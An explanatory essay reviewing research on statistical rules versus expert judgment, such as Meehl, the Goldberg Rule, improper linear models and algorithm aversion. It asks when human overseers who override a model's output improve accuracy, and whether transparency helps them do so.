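# Do Simple, Transparent Models Improve Human Oversight of Decisions?

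## What statistical rules do, and what an overseer is meant to add

Clinical prediction and statistical prediction are two ways of turning the facts of a case into a forecast or a diagnosis. In clinical prediction, a person combines the facts in their head, sometimes after discussing the case with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a statistical rule combines them, using a fixed formula, points scale or checklist that treats every case alike. The word "clinical" comes from the psychologists and psychiatrists whom researchers studied first, but it also applies to judgments by parole boards, admissions committees and loan officers.

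A person usually stays in charge even where a good rule exists. The person sees the rule's recommendation and may depart from it, and many organisations now run AI systems the same way. It seems natural to expect that people will oversee a model better when they can understand it. Testing that expectation requires first knowing how well the rules do on their own, because a person who overrules a good rule can easily make decisions worse.

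### Setting up a fair contest

The earliest test of a statistical rule against expert judgment comes from Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole. He took 21 facts about each of them, such as the crime, the sentence, the offender's age and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many pointed to success or failure, giving each fact equal weight. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but far worse at predicting failure, and that they left many cases undecided.

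The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this and similar studies in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the main passages. Meehl saw that a researcher can easily bias such a comparison by accident. If clinicians may skip doubtful cases while the formula has to answer every one, the clinicians look better than they are. The formula looks better than it is when the researcher fits its weights to the same people whose outcomes it then "predicts", because part of the fit is luck that will not recur. A fair test therefore has both methods forecast the same outcome for the same people, using weights that come from an earlier group (statisticians call this cross-validation). Both methods should also have the same facts, or the clinician should have more. Grove and Meehl applied that last condition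 when they surveyed the field four decades later, and they found no study in which the formula had more data than the clinician.

Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939 met these conditions. A clerk put two numbers, high-school rank and a college aptitude score, into an equation from an earlier class. The counsellors had both numbers, plus an interviewer's notes, further test results, an eight-page form the student had filled in and a personal interview. For women, the counsellors' forecasts correlated .69 with first-term grades and the clerk's .70. For men, the counsellors' correlated .35 and the clerk's .45. (A correlation of 0 means that forecast and outcome do not move together, and 1 means that they move together perfectly.) Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly, but in 1996 he and Grove called the gap for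 men significant. With only 73 men, the earlier verdict looks safer. Either way, the additional material gave the counsellors no visible advantage over the clerk.

Meehl counted between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. He was cautious in his conclusions because nearly all of the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, only five reported results for individual clinicians, and nothing was known about the skill of some of the clinicians.

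### The Goldberg Rule

The best-known rule in this literature sorts psychiatric patients into psychotic and neurotic. It uses the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Most of the scores measure how closely a person's answers resemble those of patients with a particular disorder. Psychologists of the time believed that the meaning of a high score on one scale depended on the pattern of the other scores. Meehl chose the task because, if they were right, adding up single scores should fail at it.

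The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found a formula that does nothing except add and subtract:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The L scale detects attempts to look good, and the others are named after paranoia, schizophrenia, hysteria and psychasthenia (an old term for anxiety and obsession). The rule classifies a patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more, and as neurotic if it is lower. A patient who scores 50, 70 and 75 on the first three scales and 65 and 72 on the last two has a total of 58 (50 + 70 + 75 − 65 − 72), so the rule classifies the patient as psychotic.

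Meehl had collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated every one. None of these cases had been used to build the rule. It got 70% of them right, compared with 62% for the average judge and 67% for the best, according to CogSci Summaries, which takes the figures from a 1989 review by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports the same comparison in correlations: .44 for the rule, .39 for the best judge and .28 for a typical one. The judges did not match the rule even after extensive practice or when they were shown its answer, according to the University of Minnesota course notes *Personality Measurement Clinstix*.

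The study counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the one the patient's hospital had settled on with fuller information. The rule was therefore predicting what other clinicians would conclude, but the 29 judges were trying to predict the same thing.

### How large the advantage is

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, statistical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were about equally accurate in the rest. The overall pattern held regardless of the kind of task or the judges' experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when the material included an interview, which counts against the view that interviews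 give human judges a special advantage.

Grove and Meehl counted how many of the same 136 studies favoured each method. They treated a difference as decisive if it was roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% of cases correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the statistical method, 8 favoured the clinicians, and the other 64 found the two about equal. They had hoped the eight would point to a field where clinicians excel, but the eight had no subject, profession or other obvious feature in common. Chance probably explains some of them, and the extra information that clinicians often had may explain others.

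This record favors formulas, but not overwhelmingly, because the two methods tied in almost half of the studies. Meehl and his colleagues counted ties in the formula's favor because formulas are cheaper, which is a sensible reason to prefer them but doesn't show that they are more accurate.

The results for hiring and university admissions look similar. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. Formulas' predictions correlated .44 with job performance and experts' predictions .28, although the experts knew the jobs and often had more information about the applicants. For promotion the figures were .42 and .36, for performance in training .31 and .16, and for students' grades .58 and .48. Under the harshest correction for weights that fit one sample too closely, the formulas'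 advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes examined but never reversed.

The remaining outcome combined faculty evaluations, exam results and degree completion. The two methods almost tied on it, at .47 and .46. The expert figure is based on only 161 students, and one sample of 38 raised it considerably, with faculty ratings reaching .74 against .54 for the formula. The faculty in that sample may have known something the formula didn't include, but with so few students the difference could also be luck.

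### Why crude rules do well

Goldberg noted that clinicians have good days and bad days, so a psychologist who sees the same profile twice may rate it differently. This random variation can only reduce accuracy, so he tried to remove it while keeping each clinician's general policy. For each of the 29 judges, he fitted a linear formula by finding the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that judge's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He then compared the formula's accuracy with the judge's.

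In 25 of 29 cases the copy was more accurate than the original. The typical gain was small, from .28 to .31. When Goldberg built the copies from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the other nine tenths, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

An equation from research on judgment shows where the gain comes from:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

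Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the true diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. C measures how closely the judge's departures from a linear formula match those of the true diagnosis. The accuracy of the copy is G × Rₑ.

For the typical judge, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The copy therefore scores .68 × .46, or .31. The judge's score includes only 77% of that, about .24, plus roughly .05 from the second term. The psychologists' departures from their own policy did contain some insight into patterns, but they lowered the score by about .07 and added back only about .05. The same trade-off applies to anyone who departs from a rule.

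Averaging many people's ratings also removes the variation. The mean rating of all 29 judges reached .35, better than the typical judge's copy and slightly better than a formula Goldberg fitted to that mean (.33). But averaging requires 29 psychologists to read every profile.

Had the copies succeeded because they distilled each expert's wisdom about how much each score matters? Dawes doubted it. With Bernard Corrigan he built formulas with random weights, ten thousand for each task, and made sure only that every variable pushed in the right direction. They also tried giving every variable the same weight. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), sets out the resulting correlations for five tasks:

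| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, judges from Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, judges from Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
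| Laboratory task with ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

Random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better than the copies every time. On three of the tasks, equal weights even beat weights estimated from data by regression. Part of the reason is that sums with different weights can still be highly correlated. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80 even though they give the variables opposite priorities, and the correlation is higher if X and Y rise and fall together. Precise weights are also hard to estimate. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights reliably improve on equal ones.

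Someone has to rescale the variables to a common spread before adding them up. Otherwise, an admissions test scored in the hundreds will outweigh a grade average that runs from 3 to 4. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that plain sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of the copies. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and their copies 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reran the comparison, and 72% of the copies were more accurate than the officers they were modeled on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

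Experts know which facts matter and in which direction, even if the weights they give those facts are no better than random ones. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, coded a set of features and rated overall severity. The overall ratings had essentially no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival once a regression combined them. Dawes and Corrigan's advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and people are good at the first part.

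### What is left for the overseer

The rules are still not very accurate in absolute terms. The Goldberg Rule misdiagnosed about 260 of the 861 patients. Dawes pointed out that a formula's forecasts of graduate success correlated .4 with later ratings, while an admissions committee's correlated only .2. A dean replied that "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the remaining variation, when much of it may be chance. The rules leave many errors for a person to correct, but an unknown share of those errors were unpredictable.

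An overseer is a person who receives a model's output and can accept or override it. Their job is to override the output when it is wrong and accept it when it is right. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. They might do this job well by knowing relevant facts that the model lacks (private information) or by noticing a pattern that a simple formula cannot express. The C of .08 among the psychologists suggests that people can notice such patterns, but that this adds little.

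Most of the studies described so far compare a person with a rule, and don't measure how well a person does when they have the rule's answer and can change it. Practitioners often say the controversy is needless because they "use both" methods. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone facing a decision about one patient or one applicant still has to combine the facts somehow. The University of Minnesota notes strictly define a rule's output as a clinical prediction once a clinician has adjusted it, but the accuracy of that adjusted prediction still has to be measured.

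Designers who want to help the overseer have mostly tried to make the model easier to understand, and they have done so in three ways. A transparent model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. The Goldberg Rule is an example, since anyone can check its result with pencil and paper. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, so that people can read it instead of the original. An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output, such as highlighted features or a written rationale. A surrogate can also serve as an explanation, but only a transparent model lets the person read the model that makes the prediction.

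Goldberg's copies were a kind of surrogate for human judges. Researchers called such formulas "paramorphic", meaning that they reproduce a judge's answers without any claim about how the judge reaches them. His copies improved on the judges because much of what they left out was human inconsistency. An accurate and perfectly consistent machine has no such inconsistency to remove, so any disagreement between it and its surrogate is a flaw in the surrogate.

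### Four outcomes and three baselines

Claims that a model "helps" people can refer to four separate outcomes. People may become better at simulating the model, which means predicting its output. They may also follow it more often, catch more of its errors, or make more accurate final decisions. An invented example shows how widely these outcomes can diverge.

A psychologist diagnoses 100 patients with the help of a rule that gets 70 of them right. Without the rule, she would get 62 right. At first she sees only the rule's diagnoses. Later she sees its formula too, and in a last round she also decides to trust the rule more.

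| | Verdict only | Formula shown | Formula shown, more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts she can predict in advance | 60 | 98 | 98 |
| Verdicts she follows | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong verdicts she corrects, out of 30 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Right verdicts she overturns, out of 70 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 66 | 66 | 68 |

Seeing the formula greatly improves her understanding but doesn't change her accuracy, because she still overrides the same 20 verdicts. Later experiments with apartment prices found much the same pattern among real participants. In the last column, her accuracy rises, but she catches half as many of the rule's errors as before. An evaluation that reported only final accuracy would count this as better oversight.

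The conclusion also depends on the baseline. The psychologist alone scores 62, the rule alone 70, and the two together 66 or 68. In every column, she does better with the rule than without it, but the two together do worse than the rule alone, so patients would have received more correct diagnoses if she had approved each of the rule's diagnoses unread.

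## When overriding a rule improves accuracy

The hypothetical psychologist loses accuracy because she overturns more right diagnoses than wrong ones. Another overseer might improve accuracy by overturning mostly wrong diagnoses, and almost anybody would do so in one kind of case.

### The broken-leg case

Meehl spent much of his career arguing for formulas, but he also gave the standard example of when to ignore one. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and it is usually right about him. Anyone who learned that he broke his leg this morning would reject the prediction. A broken-leg case is any case with a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not take into account.

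The rule leaves the fact out because statisticians weight variables using past cases, and a fact that turns up once in several thousand doesn't give them enough data to estimate a weight. They could add an item for broken legs by hand, but professors also miss films because of funerals, snowstorms and power cuts, and nobody can list every such event in advance. A person can take these events into account without a list. One of the usual reasons for keeping human judges, according to Rorer in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, is that they may recognise cues that are too rare for a regression to pick up.

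A simple weighted sum can capture most of a real pattern, even when the pattern isn't a sum. This leaves overseers little to add by spotting patterns the sum misses, an ability people also cite in defense of human judges. Rorer's team at the Oregon Research Institute programmed a computer to imitate 11 decision makers, each with its own way of combining three scores. One multiplied the scores together, and another judged applicants by their weakest score. The team then tried to reproduce each one's decisions with a weighted sum. Even for the decision maker that multiplied, the sum correlated .88 with the real decisions, and it closely matched most of the others too. The approximation fails when one fact reverses the meaning of another, but Rorer wrote that his institute had looked for realistic examples for more than ten years and found very few. A broken leg is a similar case, because it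 makes everything else in the formula irrelevant.

The example is persuasive because the fact is easy to check and its consequence is nearly certain. Most reasons for overriding a rule are harder to check and have less certain consequences. A parole interviewer who senses that a prisoner has changed may be misreading him, and the change may not last. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a Pennsylvania study in which interviewers rated prisoners before release. None of their ratings correlated more than .06 with failure on parole over the next year. A formula using three facts from the prisoners' records, which the interviewers also had, reached a correlation of .22, which is still weak.

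### How selective an overseer has to be

Take a decision with only two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one. The rule is right with probability *p*. The overseer reverses a share *h* of its errors, which helps, and a share *a* of its correct answers, which does harm. Errors make up 1 − *p* of all cases and correct answers make up *p*, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*h* − *pa*

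Accuracy rises only if the first term is larger than the second, which means:

*h*/*a* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The better the rule, the more selective the overseer has to be.

| Rule's accuracy | *h*/*a* must exceed | Accuracy after reversing 200 of 1,000 answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 4 | 68% |
| 95% | 19 | 77% |
| 99% | 99 | 79% |

In the second row, the rule is right 80% of the time, so it gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and 200 wrong. If the overseer picks 200 cases at random and reverses them, about 160 were right and 40 were wrong, so the number of correct answers falls from 800 to about 680. To break even, 100 of the 200 reversed answers must be errors. The overseer then catches half of all the errors (*h* = 0.5) and overturns an eighth of the correct answers (*a* = 0.125), so *h*/*a* is 4, the required ratio.

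Overrides therefore improve accuracy only if more than half of them fall on the rule's errors, however accurate the rule is. An 80% accurate rule is wrong in a fifth of cases, so the overseer must find a group of cases in which errors are more than two and a half times as common as usual. With a 99% accurate rule, errors must be more than fifty times as common. A broken leg meets even that requirement, because the rule is almost always wrong when one occurs.

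The invented psychologist doesn't pass, because her ratio is about 1.6 (8/30 divided by 12/70) and she needs 2.3. Trusting the rule more halves both her correct and her mistaken overrides, so the ratio stays the same. She is no better at telling the rule's good verdicts from its bad ones, and her accuracy improves only because she overrides it less often.

An overseer who correctly spots broken-leg cases, where the rule misses a decisive fact, can still lower accuracy overall. Suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and the overseer corrects its errors in 10 broken-leg cases. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. If this success encourages the overseer to reverse another 30 answers on hunches no better than chance, those reversals will replace about 24 correct answers with wrong ones and fix only about 6 errors. Accuracy then drops to about 79%, though the overseer will probably remember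 the successful corrections better than the mistakes.

### When one kind of error is worse

The condition above gives every error equal weight. When some errors do more harm than others, an overseer may have good reason to reverse an answer that is probably right. Suppose a rule recommends sending a patient home, and a wrongful discharge does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary admission. The overseer should admit the patient if the chance that the rule is wrong exceeds 1 in 11. If the rule recommends admission instead, the overseer should discharge the patient only if that chance exceeds 10 in 11.

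The general condition applies separately to each answer the rule can give:

*h*/*a* > *p*/(1 − *p*) × (cost of the error an override may create) / (cost of the error it may correct)

If the rule is right in 80% of its discharge recommendations and 80% of its admission recommendations, the required ratio drops from 4 to 0.4 for discharges and rises to 40 for admissions. Reversing recommendations at random gives a ratio of 1, so in this example even random reversals of discharges would do more good than harm. This suggests that the rule's cut-off is in the wrong place, and moving it is better than leaving overseers to compensate.

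In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied a real choice of this kind, whether to admit or discharge patients who came to the emergency department with bleeding in the gut. Their data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. The Glasgow-Blatchford score rates these patients from 0 to 23, using nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient went on to need urgent treatment for the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return in that time.

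By that standard the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed to stay, compared with about 1% for the doctors. Per 1,000 patients, the doctors avoided roughly 110 wrongful discharges but made 350 more unnecessary admissions, so their decisions were better if a wrongful discharge is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission. A fairer comparison uses the cut-off in medical guidelines, which treat patients scoring 0 or 1 as safe to send home. That rule would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed to stay and 80% of all patients, while the doctors admitted 86% of all patients.

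### What happened when experts saw the rule's answer

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed the ways of combining human and statistical prediction. He used the term "clinical synthesis" for when a person sees the formula's prediction and then makes the final judgment. Rorer cites Sawyer's review for the finding that formulas beat human judges even when the judges see the formula's prediction.

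Rorer and Goldberg gave judges the Goldberg Rule's classification of each patient, told them how accurate the rule was overall, and left them free to use it or not. In their 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that the judges generally improved a little, but that every one of them would have done better by always following the rule.

Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen ran a similar test about baseball, with a rule that was also right 70% of the time. They asked people which of several players had won a Most Valuable Player award, and told them that the winner usually came from the team that finished higher in the standings. Always following the rule would have produced 14 correct answers. Dawes and colleagues recount that people who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, even though some of them may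 have remembered who won, and they said they had used the rule less often.

Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, used a very simple rule that compared a person's IQ score with the score expected from their education and occupation. Five experienced clinicians and five interns judged test results from 24 people, half of whom had brain damage. They then judged the same results again with the rule's answer, weights and cut-off printed on the form.

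| | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interns | 15 of 24 (63%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Clinicians | 14 of 24 (58%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Rule alone | – | 20 of 24 (83%) |

This study is weak evidence that experts spoil a good rule, though researchers often cite it for that. Leli and Filskov credited a group with a correct answer only if at least four of its five members had given it, so the group scores understate how well individuals did. With the rule's help, two of the clinicians equalled its 20 correct answers and a third got 21. The gap between the clinicians and the rule was not statistically significant. The rule also made only four errors, so an overseer had little to correct and could easily beat it or fall short by luck. The study does suggest that the clinicians gained from having the rule. Most of their improvement came from seeing brain damage in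 healthy people less often, a mistake they made in six cases without the rule and one with it.

The raters also recorded how confident they were in each answer. Overseers who can tell when they are right can override the rule only in those cases, but the clinicians' confidence had an average correlation with their accuracy of only .13 when they worked alone and .27 when they had the rule.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians find too many exceptions to a rule. Clinicians correct some of the rule's errors but overturn more of its right answers. Dawes and colleagues later connected this with research on statistical copies of judges. They argued that the part of a judge's thinking that a copy leaves out is nearly worthless for prediction and also leads a person to disagree with a linear rule. They acknowledged, though, that researchers had tried giving experts a model's answer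 in only a few settings.

Dawes also looked for exceptions. The psychology department at Oregon planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Before it did, he told his colleagues on the admissions committee that the screening had already begun, then secretly included applicants from below the cut-off who had some strength that their grades and scores didn't reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, somebody above the cut-off had a comparable strength. A strength that the formula leaves out therefore justifies an exception only if the competing cases lack a comparable one.

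### The case for human input

Experts may still have information that a formula lacks. In two medical studies from 1989, doctors who had examined the patients beat formulas. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctors noticed something during the examination that the formulas didn't include. They advise finding out what it was and adding it. They point out that the successor to one of these formulas, a scoring system for intensive care, predicted survival better than doctors did. This advice works well for facts that are common and easy to record, but it can't deal with the broken leg, which is missing from the formula because it is so rare.

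In a 1990 paper on business forecasting, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch proposed another way to use what people know. They recommended "50% model + 50% manager", which means averaging the two forecasts every time. They valued the managers' inside information, which the models lacked. Averaging uses some of that information without asking managers to judge when they know better than the model, a skill the experts in the earlier tests seemed to lack.

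Averaging a manager's forecast with the model's can improve accuracy even if the manager is a much worse forecaster than the model. Suppose that neither forecast is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are unrelated. The variance of the average's error (a measure of how widely it misses) is then a quarter of the sum of the two forecasts' error variances, so the average beats the model alone as long as the manager's variance is less than three times the model's. If the manager and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the manager has to be closer to the model in accuracy for averaging to help.

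Averaging a formula's prediction with a person's works better for quantities such as sales than for yes/no decisions. It works badly when the person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. If the formula gives the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema and his friend, who knows his leg is broken, gives him a 0% chance, the average is 45%, which is obviously worse than the friend's estimate.

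An organisation can't tell whether its experts know anything that a model's inputs leave out just by comparing their accuracy with the model's. Alur and colleagues imagine an outcome that depends on two quantities, where the model's inputs include only the first. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is high or low, and is inconsistent. The model can easily be more accurate overall, even though only the expert knows anything about the second quantity.

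Their test pairs patients who are identical on everything the model uses. If the doctor knows nothing more about them, chance determines which patient receives which decision, and swapping the decisions should be as likely to add errors as to remove them. The researchers swap the decisions in a random selection of pairs, count the errors, and repeat this many times. If the real decisions almost always contain fewer errors than the shuffled ones, the doctors must be using information the model lacks.

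They applied the test to the patients with bleeding. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. It would have made no difference in the rest, mostly because the doctors admitted so many patients whatever their condition. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than one time in a thousand. The doctors may have used information that the score ignores, such as whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous.

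This is good evidence of private information, but admitting a patient can help produce the outcome that makes the admission look correct, because only patients in hospital can receive urgent treatment there. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decided on treatment and that they also counted discharged patients who came back, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The test also doesn't show that doctors would override the score well. They might know about the blood thinners and still override the score too often for other reasons.

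Some people seem to use private information well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 10% of the bail judges it studied did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 90% did worse.

### What transparency would have to change

Seeing how a rule works could help an overseer decide when to override it. A doctor who reads the items of the Glasgow-Blatchford score learns that it omits blood thinners, so patients who take them may need closer review. Knowing this could raise *h*. The doctor also learns that the score already includes blood pressure, so a low reading is not by itself a reason to override it. Without that knowledge, the doctor might count low blood pressure twice, and avoiding this would lower *a*.

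Transparency could also simply make people override more, or less, without making them any better at choosing when. These invented figures show the difference for a rule that is right 80% of the time:

| | *h* | *a* | *h*/*a* | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the formula | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 76% |
| Overrides twice as often | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 72% |
| Overrides half as often | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 78% |
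| Overturns fewer right answers | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5 | 80.8% |
| Catches more errors | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 82% |

The overseer improves on the rule only in the last two rows. Researchers have to report *h* and *a* separately to distinguish the third row from a small gain in skill, and this requires enough cases where the model is wrong.

Improving accuracy by overriding a model gets harder as the model gets more accurate. If a rule is right 95% of the time, an overseer who catches half of its errors must overturn fewer than 1 in 38 of its correct answers to improve accuracy.

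## Why people discount or follow a rule

Overseers who overturn too many right answers may be giving the rule too little weight in every case. Psychologists measure this weight by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice and letting them revise. The weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

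Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, learns that a model's estimate is 170, and settles on 156. She has moved 6 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the model's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.3. Ignoring the advice would score 0, and adopting it completely would score 1.

Moving away from the advice, to 144, would also give a score of 0.3, so researchers usually keep the sign of the change and treat such a move as negative or as zero. The score becomes erratic when the first guess is already close to the advice, because even a tiny revision can then produce a large score. The score also doesn't measure accuracy. If the man weighs 148 pounds, the revision made her estimate worse.

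The right weight depends on how accurate the two sides are. If neither the person nor the model tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate mixture gives the model a weight of

*H*² / (*H*² + *M*²)

where *H* is the typical size of the person's errors and *M* the typical size of the model's. Two equally good forecasters should each get half the weight. If the person's errors are about twice as large as the model's, the model should get about 0.8. People usually move much less than this. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the usual weight on another person's advice at 0.30 to 0.35, although 0.5 would normally be best.

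When a person and a model tend to make the same mistakes, the more accurate one deserves even more weight than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they already knew. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance.

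### Confidence and the sight of errors

In the baseball test in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), the more knowledgeable group used the rule less and did worse. In another test, people judged which students had won honours, with a helpful rule based on grades. Those who could earn money for accuracy followed the rule less and got fewer answers right, presumably because they were trying harder to find the exceptions.

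*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied how people respond after seeing a model make mistakes. Participants and a statistical model used the same facts, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well MBA students had done relative to their classmates. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how their own had, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose to base their bonus for the next ten students entirely on either the model's forecasts or their own.

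People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was also true when the alternative was another participant, and in two experiments where people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Seeing a human's errors didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. Across all the experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better, but they were still less likely to choose it than people who had seen none of its forecasts.

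This looks irrational, but some loss of confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, participants said how well they expected the model and themselves to do:

| | People who had seen no forecasts expected | People who had seen both sets expected | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model ranks exactly right, of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States the participant ranks exactly right, of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
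| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Participant's average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People initially expected far too many perfect forecasts from the model. Seeing it perform made this expectation more realistic, but also made them too pessimistic about the model's average error. They still expected it to beat them on average. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Many people therefore bet against the model even though they believed it was the better forecaster. When people were equally confident in the model and the human, most chose the human.

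People's confidence in their own judgment also affects whether they use a model, separately from their confidence in the model. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and others only for closer forecasts. The easier target made participants more confident in themselves (3.2 versus 2.7 on a five-point scale) and less likely to choose the model, but it didn't change their confidence in the model.

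Participants also said that the model was good at weighing information consistently and that they were good at learning from mistakes. When forecasting students' success, they also thought humans were better at detecting exceptions. This broken-leg argument doesn't apply here, because participants had only the facts that the model had and nothing further that could reveal an exception.

### A small amount of control

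If people dislike a model because they can't correct it when it seems wrong, letting them adjust its forecasts might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. They told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

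How far people could adjust a model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a later experiment with about 800 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. On average, people used only part of their limit. Those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 5, and those with a limit of 2 moved it by 1.3.

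The effect also lasted after people saw the results. In the last experiment, participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how large their errors were, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from using the model, not from adjusting it. In the second round, people who made small adjustments missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, and people who used the model's forecasts unchanged missed by 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who adjusted freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment missed by 24.5. People chose their own method in this round, so some groups may have had more careless forecasters than others. But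 in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods, unlimited adjustment also made forecasts worse than the model's.

Letting people make small adjustments to a good model's predictions is a very effective way to get them to use the model, but a poor way to get them to oversee it. A limit of 2 percentiles prevents nearly all harmful overrides, but it also rules out the large correction needed in a broken-leg case, where a person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. The limit did little harm in these tasks because participants knew nothing that the model didn't.

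### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg's team found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Some were told that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the estimates. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people.

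People showed the same preference when they forecast songs' chart positions and how attractive one person would find another. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the attraction result, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

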